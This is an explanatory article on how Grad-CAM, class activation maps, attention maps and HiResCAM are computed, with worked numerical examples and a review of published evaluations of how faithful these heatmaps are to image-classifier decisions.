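# Grad-CAM and attention maps as explanations of image-recognition networks

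## What an explanation heatmap is meant to show

An image-recognition network turns the pixels of a picture into a score for each category it has learned, such as "boat" or "horse". It does this through millions of arithmetic operations, and the score doesn't show which part of the picture produced it. An explanation heatmap is meant to show this with a coloured overlay on the picture, bright over the regions that supposedly mattered and dark elsewhere. Two especially common kinds are Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) and attention maps. Grad-CAM works backwards from a class score to the network's internal activity, while attention maps display weights that some networks compute while processing the image. The heatmaps look alike but come from different quantities, and researchers disagree about how far either kind shows what determined the output.

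### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional network computes its scores with filters. A filter is a small grid of learned numbers, often 3×3, that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. A filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right gives zero on a patch of even brightness and a large value wherever dark turns to light from left to right, so it detects one kind of edge. The grid of results is called a feature map, or channel, and its entries are called activations. Each layer has many filters, so it produces many channels, and the next layer's filters slide over the whole stack. This lets later layers respond to textures and object parts as well as edges.

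The network shrinks the grid as it processes the image. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, ends with a grid of only 7×7 cells and 2,048 channels, according to the layer table in *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that used the network. Any heatmap that starts from the final grid is just as coarse, even if it looks smooth after enlargement. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), each cell of a 14×14 grid covered a 16×16 patch of pixels, so the maps could show which region mattered but not the boundaries of individual fingers.

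A cell also depends on more of the image than the patch it sits over. Its receptive field is the region of the input that can affect it, and this grows with every layer. Three 3×3 convolutions in a row give a field of 7×7 pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated a field 483 pixels wide for the final cells of ResNet-50, which usually works on images 224 pixels wide, so any pixel in the image can affect even a corner cell. But pixels near the centre of the field count for more. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that the influence falls off roughly as a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. Laying a cell's value over the patch beneath it is therefore a fair approximation.

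The last steps are simple enough to do by hand. For example, a tiny network might have a final grid with four cells and three channels, one responding to hulls, one to rippled water and one to clouds. (Channels in real networks seldom have such clear meanings.) The picture shows a boat at the upper right, with sea along the bottom and clouds above.

| | Hull channel | Water channel | Cloud channel | Contribution to "boat" |
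|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left cell | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Upper right cell | 4 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Lower left cell | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Lower right cell | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean of channel | 1 | 3 | 4 | |
| Learned weight for "boat" | 1 | 2 | 0 | Total: 7 |

Global average pooling replaces each channel with its mean, here 1, 3 and 4. The classifier multiplies each mean by a weight it has learned for the class "boat" and adds the results to get the class score, or logit, which is 1×1 + 2×3 + 0×4 = 7. Every other class has its own weights and logit. Finally, the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities.

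The gradient of the score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score changes when that activation changes slightly. Raising the water activation in any one cell by 1 raises the channel's mean by a quarter and the boat score by 0.5. The same change in the hull channel raises the boat score by 0.25, and in the cloud channel it has no effect. One can also compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that this gradient is large at pixels where a small change would most change the prediction. Such pixel maps tend to be noisy, while the final feature maps are coarser but more closely tied to the class.

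A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a feature, not how much that feature contributes to it. The water channel has a gradient of 0.5 even in the upper cells, which contain no water and add nothing to the score through that channel. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about gradients in general in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM combines gradients with activations by weighting each feature map by its averaged gradient.

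### Attention as weighting that depends on the input

A network's filters stay fixed after training, but it computes attention weights anew for each image. An attention weight is a number that scales how much of a channel, location or token passes on to later layers. For example, a network might turn the water channel up and the cloud channel down. Tokens are used in vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps of the kind described above. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and uses attention weights to control how information from the patches mixes. Researchers use the term "attention map" loosely, which causes confusion. *Tell Me Where to Look* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) calls its Grad-CAM heatmaps "attention maps", and *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists Grad-CAM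 among attention-based presentations. In the stricter sense, an attention map displays attention weights that the network itself used, which a Grad-CAM heatmap does not.

### Four questions that one picture may seem to answer

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, find no consensus on what these heatmaps are for. A viewer might read one as answering any of four questions, and in the toy network the answers differ.

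*Where is the object?* The boat is in the upper right cell.

A map of raw activity shows where the network has strong activations. Summing the channels gives 8 and 12 in the upper cells and 6 in each of the lower ones, so this map would highlight the top of the picture. Most of that activity is a response to cloud, which has no effect on the boat score.

An attention map shows where the network routed information. Suppose the network had an attention step before pooling that passed the upper left cell in full and halved the other three. The map would be brightest at the upper left, though that cell contains only cloud, and halving the other cells would reduce the boat score from 7 to 3.5. The map would record the weighting accurately but would be a poor guide to what supports "boat".

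An explanation heatmap is meant to show which regions determined the class score. Here, the two water cells supply 6 of the 7 points. Setting the hull channel to zero would lower the score to 6, while setting the water channel to zero would lower it to 1.

Only the last of these questions is about explaining the classification, and even that question needs to be more precise. Suppose the network also has a class "surfboard", with weight 2 on water and zero on the other channels, giving it a score of 6. Water is the main reason the boat score is high, but the one-point lead over "surfboard" comes entirely from the hull. For this reason, Elisha and colleagues separate "why this class?" from "why this class and not that one?". In their example, fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the image is a dog rather than a cat.

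### A boat recognised by its water

Li and colleagues found a counterpart to the toy picture in a real network. They trained a convolutional network on PASCAL VOC 2012, a benchmark of photographs with 20 classes of object, and its Grad-CAM heatmaps for "boat" lay on the sea rather than on the boats. To check whether the heatmaps were wrong, the researchers collected 50 pictures of boats without water and 50 of water without boats. Accuracy was 83% on the benchmark's validation images but 42% on the boats without water, and the network reported a boat in 70% of the pictures that contained only water. With 50 pictures per group the percentages are rough, but the drop is too large to put down to sampling. The heatmaps were correct as explanations, because this network did rely heavily on water. The researchers needed the extra pictures to establish this, since the heatmaps alone could not show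 whether the method or the network was at fault.

In an older version of the example, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher-vector classifier, an earlier technique that summarises hand-designed image features. It used another heatmap method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the score backwards over the pixels. The Fisher-vector model recognised boats by the water at the bottom of the picture, while the neural network relied on the boat's silhouette. In a picture of a shipwreck on land, the outline of the wreck still contributed to the network's score for "boat", but the Fisher-vector model classified the picture as "aeroplane".

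Benchmark results barely showed such differences. The two models had nearly equal average precision on horses, 80.5% and 81.6%, although the Fisher-vector model relied largely on a copyright tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car made the model classify the car as a horse.

Whether a network uses the background depends on the network and its training data, which is why people want heatmaps. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), an earlier comparison of the same two types of model, was too general in concluding that deep networks decide from the object and ignore its context. The network that Li and colleagues trained is a counterexample, and Lapuschkin and colleagues later found that their own network partly identified aeroplanes by the artificial padding at the image border.

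### Faithfulness, plausibility and localization

The boat example shows the difference between localization and faithfulness. Localization is how well the highlighted area coincides with an annotated object. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what determined the network's output. A heatmap that highlights the water localizes the boat badly but may still be faithful. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, argue from cases like this that overlap with the object must never be used to test whether an explanation is correct, because a map that correctly shows a network relying on the background would score badly. Overlap is informative only when there are independent grounds for trusting the map, in which case little overlap means that the network relies on things outside the object.

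Plausibility is how reasonable or convincing a map looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, wrote about language models, but their distinction between plausibility and faithfulness also applies to images. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but wrong explanation of how the program works. This may be worse than no explanation, since the judge will act on it. They also argue that human ratings can measure only plausibility, because people who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. A heatmap that closely covers the boat will tend to look convincing whether or not the network used the boat.

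Researchers disagree about how strict a standard faithfulness should be. Draelos and Carin hold that only a mathematical proof can show that a method is faithful to a type of network. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found, because any explanation simplifies the model, so they ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. These positions are partly compatible, because a proof is possible where the path from the final grid to the score is as short as in the toy network, but it does not cover most of what happens before that grid.

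Heatmaps also rely on the assumption that the parts of the input contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify without endorsing. The assumption holds in the toy network, where the cells' contributions add up. It would fail in a network that gave a high boat score only when hull and water appeared together. Removing either one would lose the high score, and no way of dividing the credit between them would show that the network needs both.

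A class-specific map changes with the class being explained. In the toy network, the contributions to "boat" lie mostly on the water, while those to a class "sky" with a large weight on clouds would lie at the top of the picture. A map of summed activations or a plain display of attention weights is class-agnostic, meaning it would be the same for both classes, because the network computes activations and attention weights once per image. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, a class-agnostic map may be bright on both animals and cannot separate the evidence for one from the evidence for the other.

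### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly faithful map of locations doesn't show which property of a region mattered. In the toy network, the heatmap gets one number per cell by adding up the contributions of all the channels, so the total doesn't distinguish a contribution from a colour channel from one from a shape channel.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, illustrate this limitation with a photograph that a network classified as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap marked the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but didn't show whether their colour, their shape or both were decisive. Heatmaps for other birds were hardly more informative, since they nearly always marked the head or upper body whatever the species. When the researchers kept the channels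 separate and looked up which training-style images each one responded to, they found that the most relevant single feature was a dotted texture, which they located on the bird's torso. The researchers name such features by interpreting example images, so this method requires a judgement that a plain heatmap does not. But a viewer who sees a bright patch on a bird's head and concludes that the network used the red stripe is making the same kind of judgement with less evidence.

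## How Grad-CAM computes its map

Class activation mapping, which preceded Grad-CAM, applies only to networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, such as the toy network that recognised a boat by the water around it. In these networks, the heatmap follows directly from the arithmetic of the class score. Grad-CAM generalises the calculation to networks with other designs, where it is an approximation.

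### Class activation mapping

The method rests on swapping the order of two sums. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the activation of channel k in cell (i, j), Z the number of cells, and wₖ the weight that the classifier has learned for channel k and the class in question. The network averages each channel over the cells and then adds up the weighted channels:

S = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The result is the same if one adds up the weighted channels first, inside each cell, and averages over the cells afterwards:

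S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) ]

The bracket contains one number per cell, and these numbers form the class activation map. Their mean is the class score, so the map divides the whole score among the cells. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), using a sum instead of the mean, which changes the map only by the factor Z. They also set the classifier's bias to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy. The bias is a constant added to each class score, so it would not belong to any cell.

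Suppose a network's final convolutional layer has two 2×2 channels, A1 = [[4, 0], [0, 2]] and A2 = [[0, 3], [1, 0]], with weights of 2 and −1 for some class. The channel means are 1.5 and 1, so the class score is 2×1.5 − 1×1 = 2. The class activation map is 2×A1 − A2 = [[8, −3], [−1, 4]], which also has a mean of 2. The upper left cell raises the score most, and the upper right cell lowers it most.

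The map is class-specific. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that in a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

The drawback is the restriction on the network's design. VGG-16 and AlexNet, two widely used convolutional networks of the time, end in several fully connected layers, which give every cell of every channel its own weights and mix the results repeatedly, so there is no single weight per channel to put into the formula. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed these layers, added a new convolutional layer and global average pooling, and retrained the networks on the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories. The share of validation images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for the VGG network and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, although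 adding two more convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's figure to 44.9%. A map made this way explains the rebuilt network rather than the original.

### Replacing the learned weights with gradients

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) removed the need for retraining by taking the channel weights from gradients, which exist for any network whose score is a differentiable function of its feature maps.

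The calculation begins with the choice of a class, which need not be the one that the network predicted. The usual starting point is the logit, not the probability. A probability is a less direct measure of the evidence for a class, because it also rises when the scores of other classes fall. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, worked out how this affects the map. Let M be a class's Grad-CAM map before negative values are removed, and p its probability. The map computed from the probability of class c is then

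p(c) × Σ p(k) × [M(c) − M(k)], summed over all other classes k.

The probability map is therefore built from differences between classes. If "boat" and "surfboard" were the toy network's only classes, the logit map for "boat" would mostly highlight the water. In the probability map, the water would cancel out, leaving only the cell with the hull.

Cai shows a photograph of a dog and a cat in which the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlights the dog, but the probability map does not. *Score-CAM* (2019), which proposes weighting channels by scores instead of gradients, reports the same contrast in one photograph. Cai considers highlighting the dog a mistake, but it may be accurate, because features that the two animals share, such as fur, could raise the logit for "tiger cat".

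Probabilities also have a practical drawback. When the network is almost certain of one class, the probabilities of all others are close to zero, and by Cai's formula so is the whole map. A ResNet-18 gave the class "axolotl" a probability within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, and the probability map did not highlight the animal. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) cautions about probabilities for the same reason. When comparing two particular classes, one can avoid the problem by starting from the difference between their logits. Finer-CAM, which Eshghi and colleagues review, does this with the target class and one that closely resembles it.

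Next, backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards through the network, one layer at a time. It starts with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other class, and stops at the last convolutional layer. This gives a gradient for every cell of every channel in that layer. In the worked example, the gradient is 0.5 in every cell of A1 and −0.25 in every cell of A2.

Grad-CAM then averages each channel's gradients over all positions to get one weight per channel:

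αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

In the example, averaging changes nothing, so the weights are 0.5 and −0.25. These are the learned weights, 2 and −1, divided by the number of cells, Z. The same holds for any network with global average pooling and one linear layer, because each cell affects the score only through its channel's mean. For these networks, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the class activation map divided by Z, as long as both methods treat negative values the same way.

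In VGG-16, the gradients generally differ from cell to cell because the fully connected layers treat positions differently, and averaging discards these differences. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a partial linearization because it treats the rest of the network as if the score rose or fell in a straight line with each channel. Cai defends the averaging because gradients can be noisy or vanish, whereas the feature maps reliably preserve the layout of the image. However, averaging can make the map highlight cells that did not raise the score. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried using the largest gradient in each channel instead of the average, but this barely changed how well the maps located objects.

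### From channel weights to a picture

The remaining steps are simple, but each one loses information. The table follows the worked example through all of them except the enlargement.

| | A1 | A2 | 0.5 × A1 | −0.25 × A2 | Sum | After ReLU | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left cell | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Upper right cell | 0 | 3 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower left cell | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
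| Lower right cell | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | |

Adding the weighted channels gives one number per cell, [[2, −0.75], [−0.25, 1]], each a quarter of the corresponding value in the class activation map. The four numbers add up to 2, the class score. As in the toy network, the sum hides the separate channels. It also hides conflicts between them. If one channel adds 3 in a cell and another subtracts 3, the cell gets the same zero as a cell to which no channel contributes.

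ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Selvaraju and colleagues apply it to show only what supports the class, and because negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. The map then no longer adds up to the score. In the example, its total is 3, while the score is 2. A viewer also can't tell a cell that counted against the class from an irrelevant one. Cai therefore argues that the map before ReLU is the real explanation, and adds that ReLU, if used, should come after the channels are summed. Some later variants apply it to each channel separately, so a cell with contributions of 3 and −5 would appear as support of 3 when its net effect is −2.

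The map is still as small as the grid, so the next step enlarges it to the size of the image and rescales its values. *On Thin Ice* (2025), which applied two relatives of Grad-CAM to aerial photographs of animals, used a typical procedure. Bilinear interpolation fills in the pixels between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest cells. Min–max normalisation then subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, so the map runs from 0 to 1. In the example, normalisation gives [[1, 0], [0, 0.5]].

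Normalisation removes the map's absolute scale. If both channel weights in the example were a hundred times smaller, the score would be 0.02 instead of 2, but the picture would be identical. Min–max normalisation can also hide positive evidence. It turns a map of [[5, 4], [4, 4]] into [[1, 0], [0, 0]], so three cells appear dark even though each contributed 80% as much as the bright one.

An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows why the scale matters. They imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 classified it as "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals. The researchers present this as robustness to manipulated images. It also means that Grad-CAM can produce a clear, well-placed heatmap for a class to which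 the network assigns almost no probability.

The values before normalisation carry some information about whether a class is present. In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for a network's top five predictions and rejected a prediction if its map's maximum fell below a threshold. They counted a hit if they correctly rejected an absent class or if the map's brightest point lay on an object of the right class. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for c-MWP, a competing method that also traces a class score back through the network. The finished picture can't be used to reject predictions this way because every map that isn't uniform peaks at 1 after normalisation. CAPE, another method in Eshghi and colleagues' review, is designed to make the values comparable across classes.

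Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass. Cai ran it with ResNet-50 on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set in 30 minutes. Score-CAM, which needs a separate forward pass for every channel, would have taken more than 32 hours.

### Choosing the layer

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, but people usually apply it only to the last one, according to *Combi-CAM* (2026), which combines several layers to explain how a network guesses where a photograph was taken. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last layer as the best compromise because its channels respond to complex patterns, such as object parts, and it still has the spatial layout that the fully connected layers after it lose. When they computed maps for "tiger cat" at progressively earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, the maps became steadily worse at locating the cat. Earlier layers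 have finer grids, but their channels respond to local patterns such as edges, which occur all over a picture.

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a 14×14 grid, which is finer than ResNet-50's but still too coarse for thin objects. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for training a network to outline objects. The maps failed to highlight some bicycles, which the researchers attribute to the low resolution.

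"The last layer" can also be ambiguous. *CASE* (2025) tested whether the maps for different classes differ in the network DenseNet-201. The maps were clearly distinct at the last convolution, although few of the activations there were above zero. The results were less consistent at a normalisation layer near the end of the network. A published heatmap is therefore hard to interpret or reproduce unless its authors name the exact layer.

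### Guided Grad-CAM and the negated map

Grad-CAM's map is too coarse to show whether the cat's stripes mattered, even when it shows that the cat did. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combined Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, an earlier method that computes gradients back to the pixels and sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU layer. Its pictures show edges and textures sharply but are almost the same for "boxer" and "tiger cat". Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it pixel by pixel with the Guided Backpropagation picture. The result for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog.

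Grad-CAM determines the region shown in this picture, and that region depends on the class, but the detail inside it comes from a method that hardly distinguishes between classes. Stripes may therefore appear because they supported "tiger cat", or only because they are strong edges in a region that supported it. Guided Grad-CAM did badly in later tests that randomised a network's weights, which is another reason not to rely on its detail.

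Another modification recovers some of the evidence that ReLU removes. Reversing the sign of every gradient before averaging also reverses the sign of the summed map, so ReLU then keeps the cells that counted against the class. In the worked example, the negated map is [[0, 0.75], [0.25, 0]]. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, because removing what is in those regions should raise the network's confidence in the class. In the example, setting the 3 in A2 to zero raises the score from 2 to 2.75. In a deep network, the gradient is accurate only for small changes, so confirming the effect would require removing the object and running the network again.

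Normalisation also causes a problem here because it scales both the largest value of the negated map, 0.75, and the largest value of the ordinary map, 2, to full brightness. The evidence for and against the class would therefore look equally strong if the two maps were placed side by side.

### Captions and questions about pictures

Any differentiable output can take the place of the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a captioning system in which VGG-16 processes the image and a recurrent language model generates the caption. They took the gradient of the caption's log probability with respect to the last convolutional layer. For one caption, the map covered every kite and person in the picture, although they were small. For another, it covered a pizza and a man but not the woman nearby, whom the caption didn't mention.

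A more systematic test gave weaker results. In a later version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues ran another captioning model on 1,000 randomly chosen pictures from the COCO dataset and made a separate map for each word that named a visible object. The brightest point of the map lay on an object of the right kind only 30.0% of the time. A miss could mean that the map was wrong or that the model had inferred the word from the surroundings or the rest of the sentence, and the test can't show which.

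The researchers also used Grad-CAM to explain systems that answer questions about pictures. These systems choose from about 1,000 possible answers, so each answer is a class with its own score. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map highlighted the red lower part for the answer "red", the yellow cap for "yellow", and the whole hydrant for "yellow and red". They then compared maps for 1,374 pairs of questions and pictures with records of where people had looked to answer the same questions, and found a rank correlation of 0.136. This is better than chance, but agreement with people measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

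### The original evaluation

Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well Grad-CAM located objects, how well it agreed with another explanation method, and whether people could use its pictures. They also demonstrated practical uses, such as finding that a classifier meant to distinguish doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles.

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" tests localization on ImageNet by drawing a box around the largest connected area where the map exceeds 15% of its maximum. A prediction counts as correct only if both the class and the box are right. With VGG-16, Grad-CAM's error for the top prediction was 56.51%, against 57.20% for class activation mapping on its retrained version of the network. When any of the top five predictions could count, Grad-CAM had the higher error, at 46.41% against 45.14%.

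Grad-CAM's small lead on the top prediction seems to come from the classifier, not the maps. The unmodified VGG-16 misclassified 30.38% of the images and the retrained version 33.40%. Dividing the share of images with both class and box correct by the share with the class correct shows that Grad-CAM's box was right for about 62% of the correctly classified images, and the class activation map's box for about 64%. The test does support the practical argument for Grad-CAM, that it locates objects about as well without rebuilding the network. In the final version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues list identical errors for the two methods on GoogLeNet, as the algebra predicts for a network that already ends in global average pooling.

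The researchers also used localization to justify Grad-CAM's design, but their results show the limits of localization as a measure of explanation. In a simplified version of the test, leaving out ReLU raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%. But replacing every gradient with its absolute value lowered the error from 59.65% to 58.19%. Using absolute values treats evidence against a class as evidence for it, and in the worked example it would turn the −0.75 in the upper right cell into +0.75. This makes the explanation worse but the boxes slightly better, probably because most ImageNet pictures contain a single main object, so almost any strong activity is likely to lie on it.

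To test how faithful the maps were to the network, Selvaraju and colleagues compared them with occlusion maps, which show how far the class score falls when each patch of the image is covered in turn. Over 2,510 PASCAL VOC images, the average rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than earlier methods.

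A rank correlation is 1 if two maps put all locations in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. A value of 0.254 means that the places Grad-CAM ranks highly tend to be places where covering the image lowers the score. This tendency is stronger than for Guided Backpropagation, but it's still weak. For a single pair of maps, a correlation of that size would mean that one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Because the value is an average, it also doesn't show whether most images had a weak match or whether some matched well and others not at all. The result therefore supports comparing the methods, but it doesn't justify trusting the heatmap of any particular picture.

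The occlusion maps are an imperfect standard, so the low figure doesn't prove that Grad-CAM is mostly wrong either. Covering a patch creates a picture unlike those the network was trained on, and the result depends on the patch's size. Selvaraju and colleagues tried six sizes, from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels, and recommended 35×35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness, which is a judgement about appearance. Large parts of most pictures also have little effect on the score, so the ranking of locations within them is close to arbitrary, which would lower the correlation even for a good map.

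The studies with people used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one study, 43 workers saw explanations of pictures that contained objects from exactly two categories, and had to say which category each explanation depicted. The study used 90 combinations of picture and category and collected nine answers for each explanation. Workers chose correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 11 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing, and 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, which was no better than chance. The improvement is evidence that the explanations depend on the class, but not that they show what the network used.

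The other study tested whether explanations help people recognise the better of two networks. The researchers chose pictures that AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 had both classified correctly, and showed 54 workers an explanation from each network. The workers rated which network was more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation, so workers preferred the better network with either method. They may have preferred VGG-16 because its explanations covered the object more neatly, in which case they were judging plausibility. Both studies tested Guided Grad-CAM rather than the plain heatmap that most people now use, so they provide no direct evidence on how well people understand Grad-CAM itself.

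## When Grad-CAM highlights regions the network did not use

Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight and applies it in every cell of the grid. This is correct if the later layers treat all cells alike, as global average pooling does. But a network with a fully connected layer after its last convolution can use a channel at the bottom of the picture and not at the top, which a single weight can't represent. Draelos and Carin showed that Grad-CAM may then highlight places that had no effect on the class score.

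### The averaging error

Suppose the network has the same two channels as in the worked example, A1 = [[4, 0], [0, 2]] and A2 = [[0, 3], [1, 0]], but feeds them into a fully connected layer without pooling them first. This layer multiplies each cell of each channel by its own weight and adds up the products. For this class, the weights are [[0, 2], [2, 4]] for A1 and [[0, −2], [0, −2]] for A2. The class score is again 2.

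| | A1 × weight | A2 × weight | True contribution | Grad-CAM before ReLU | Finished Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left cell | 4 × 0 | 0 × 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Upper right cell | 0 × 2 | 3 × −2 | −6 | −3 | 0 |
| Lower left cell | 0 × 2 | 1 × 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lower right cell | 2 × 4 | 0 × −2 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |

The gradient in each cell is the weight that the layer applies there. Averaging the gradients gives 2 for A1 and −1 for A2, so Grad-CAM computes 2×A1 − A2 and produces the same finished map as for the pooled network, [[1, 0], [0, 0.5]]. The map is brightest in the upper left cell, which this network multiplies by zero. Changing the activation of 4 in that cell to 0 or to 400 would leave the class score at 2. With 400, the brightness of the lower right cell, the only one that supports the class, would fall from 0.5 to 0.005.

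The weight of 2 for A1 comes entirely from the other three cells, but Grad-CAM also applies it to the upper left cell. As Draelos and Carin point out, one weight per channel can only scale a feature map or reverse all its signs, so it can't change the relative strength of the cells within the channel. Here A1 is twice as active in the upper left cell as in the lower right, and A2 is inactive in both. Any method that gives A1 a single positive weight will therefore make the upper left cell twice as bright as the lower right.

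*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes the same problem as a violation of the dummy axiom. Under this axiom, which comes from the theory of fair credit assignment, a component that never changes the result should get no credit. Grad-CAM can violate it when the gradients vary by position, which is common at layers deep inside a network.

### HiResCAM and its proof

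Draelos and Carin propose leaving out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM (high-resolution class activation mapping), multiplies each gradient by the activation in the same cell and then adds up the channels:

H(i, j) = Σₖ [∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)] × Aₖ(i, j)

Despite the name, the map has no more cells than Grad-CAM's. The extra detail comes from letting the weight vary between cells.

For a network that ends in one fully connected layer, the proof that this map is correct is short. The class score is

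S = b + Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖ(i, j) Aₖ(i, j) ]

where b is the bias. The gradient of S with respect to Aₖ(i, j) is wₖ(i, j). Putting this into the formula for H(i, j) gives exactly the bracket, which is the amount that cell (i, j) adds to the score. The whole map therefore adds up to the score minus the bias, and a cell that the layer ignores gets zero. In the example, HiResCAM gives [[0, −6], [0, 8]]. After ReLU and normalisation, only the lower right cell is bright.

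The proof covers only the last convolutional layer, and only if a single fully connected layer follows it. VGG-16 has three, with a ReLU after each of the first two, and there the gradient describes only small changes. For example, suppose a and b are the activations of two cells in different channels, and the later layers compute

S = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

The score is 0 when both activations are 0, and 1 when either or both are 1. When both are 1, a small change in either has no effect on the score, so both gradients are zero. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM would both produce a blank map, although the network needs at least one of the two cells. Researchers call this saturation. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that avoids such failures in every network and still gives class-specific maps. For sensitive applications, they recommend choosing a network for which the proof holds.

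In networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, such as the standard versions of ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical final heatmaps at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM's gradient averaging is therefore no reason to distrust its heatmaps at that layer. At earlier layers the two methods can differ, but neither is guaranteed to highlight only regions the network used.

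### Comparisons on photographs and CT scans

Pooling removes the difference between the methods, so Draelos and Carin replaced it with one fully connected layer in a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121. They trained the networks on 7,087 images and tested them on the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012. They measured each map's distance from the cells' true contributions as the square root of the summed squared differences.

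With the ResNet, Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. With the DenseNet, it ranged from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class, which follows from the proof and so isn't an independent finding. The experiment shows that Grad-CAM's error also occurs outside invented examples and that its size depends heavily on the class. In both networks, the error was largest for aeroplanes, birds, cats and dogs.

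Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the outlines of objects slightly better than HiResCAM did. The researchers measured this with intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the highlight and the object by the total area they cover. For each method, class and network, they used the brightness threshold that gave the highest score. Grad-CAM averaged 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% with the ResNet, and 29.4% against 28.9% with the DenseNet. The order varied by class. Grad-CAM led by 8 percentage points on sofas with the ResNet, while HiResCAM led by 6 on birds with the DenseNet.

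Grad-CAM's advantage probably comes from highlighting more than the places the network used. If a network recognises a sofa by one armrest, a map that also covers the rest of the sofa will overlap better with its outline. When the researchers examined one photograph channel by channel, they found that averaging put more emphasis on channels that happened to cover more of the object. This wider highlighting makes Grad-CAM a useful starting point for outlining objects but a less accurate explanation.

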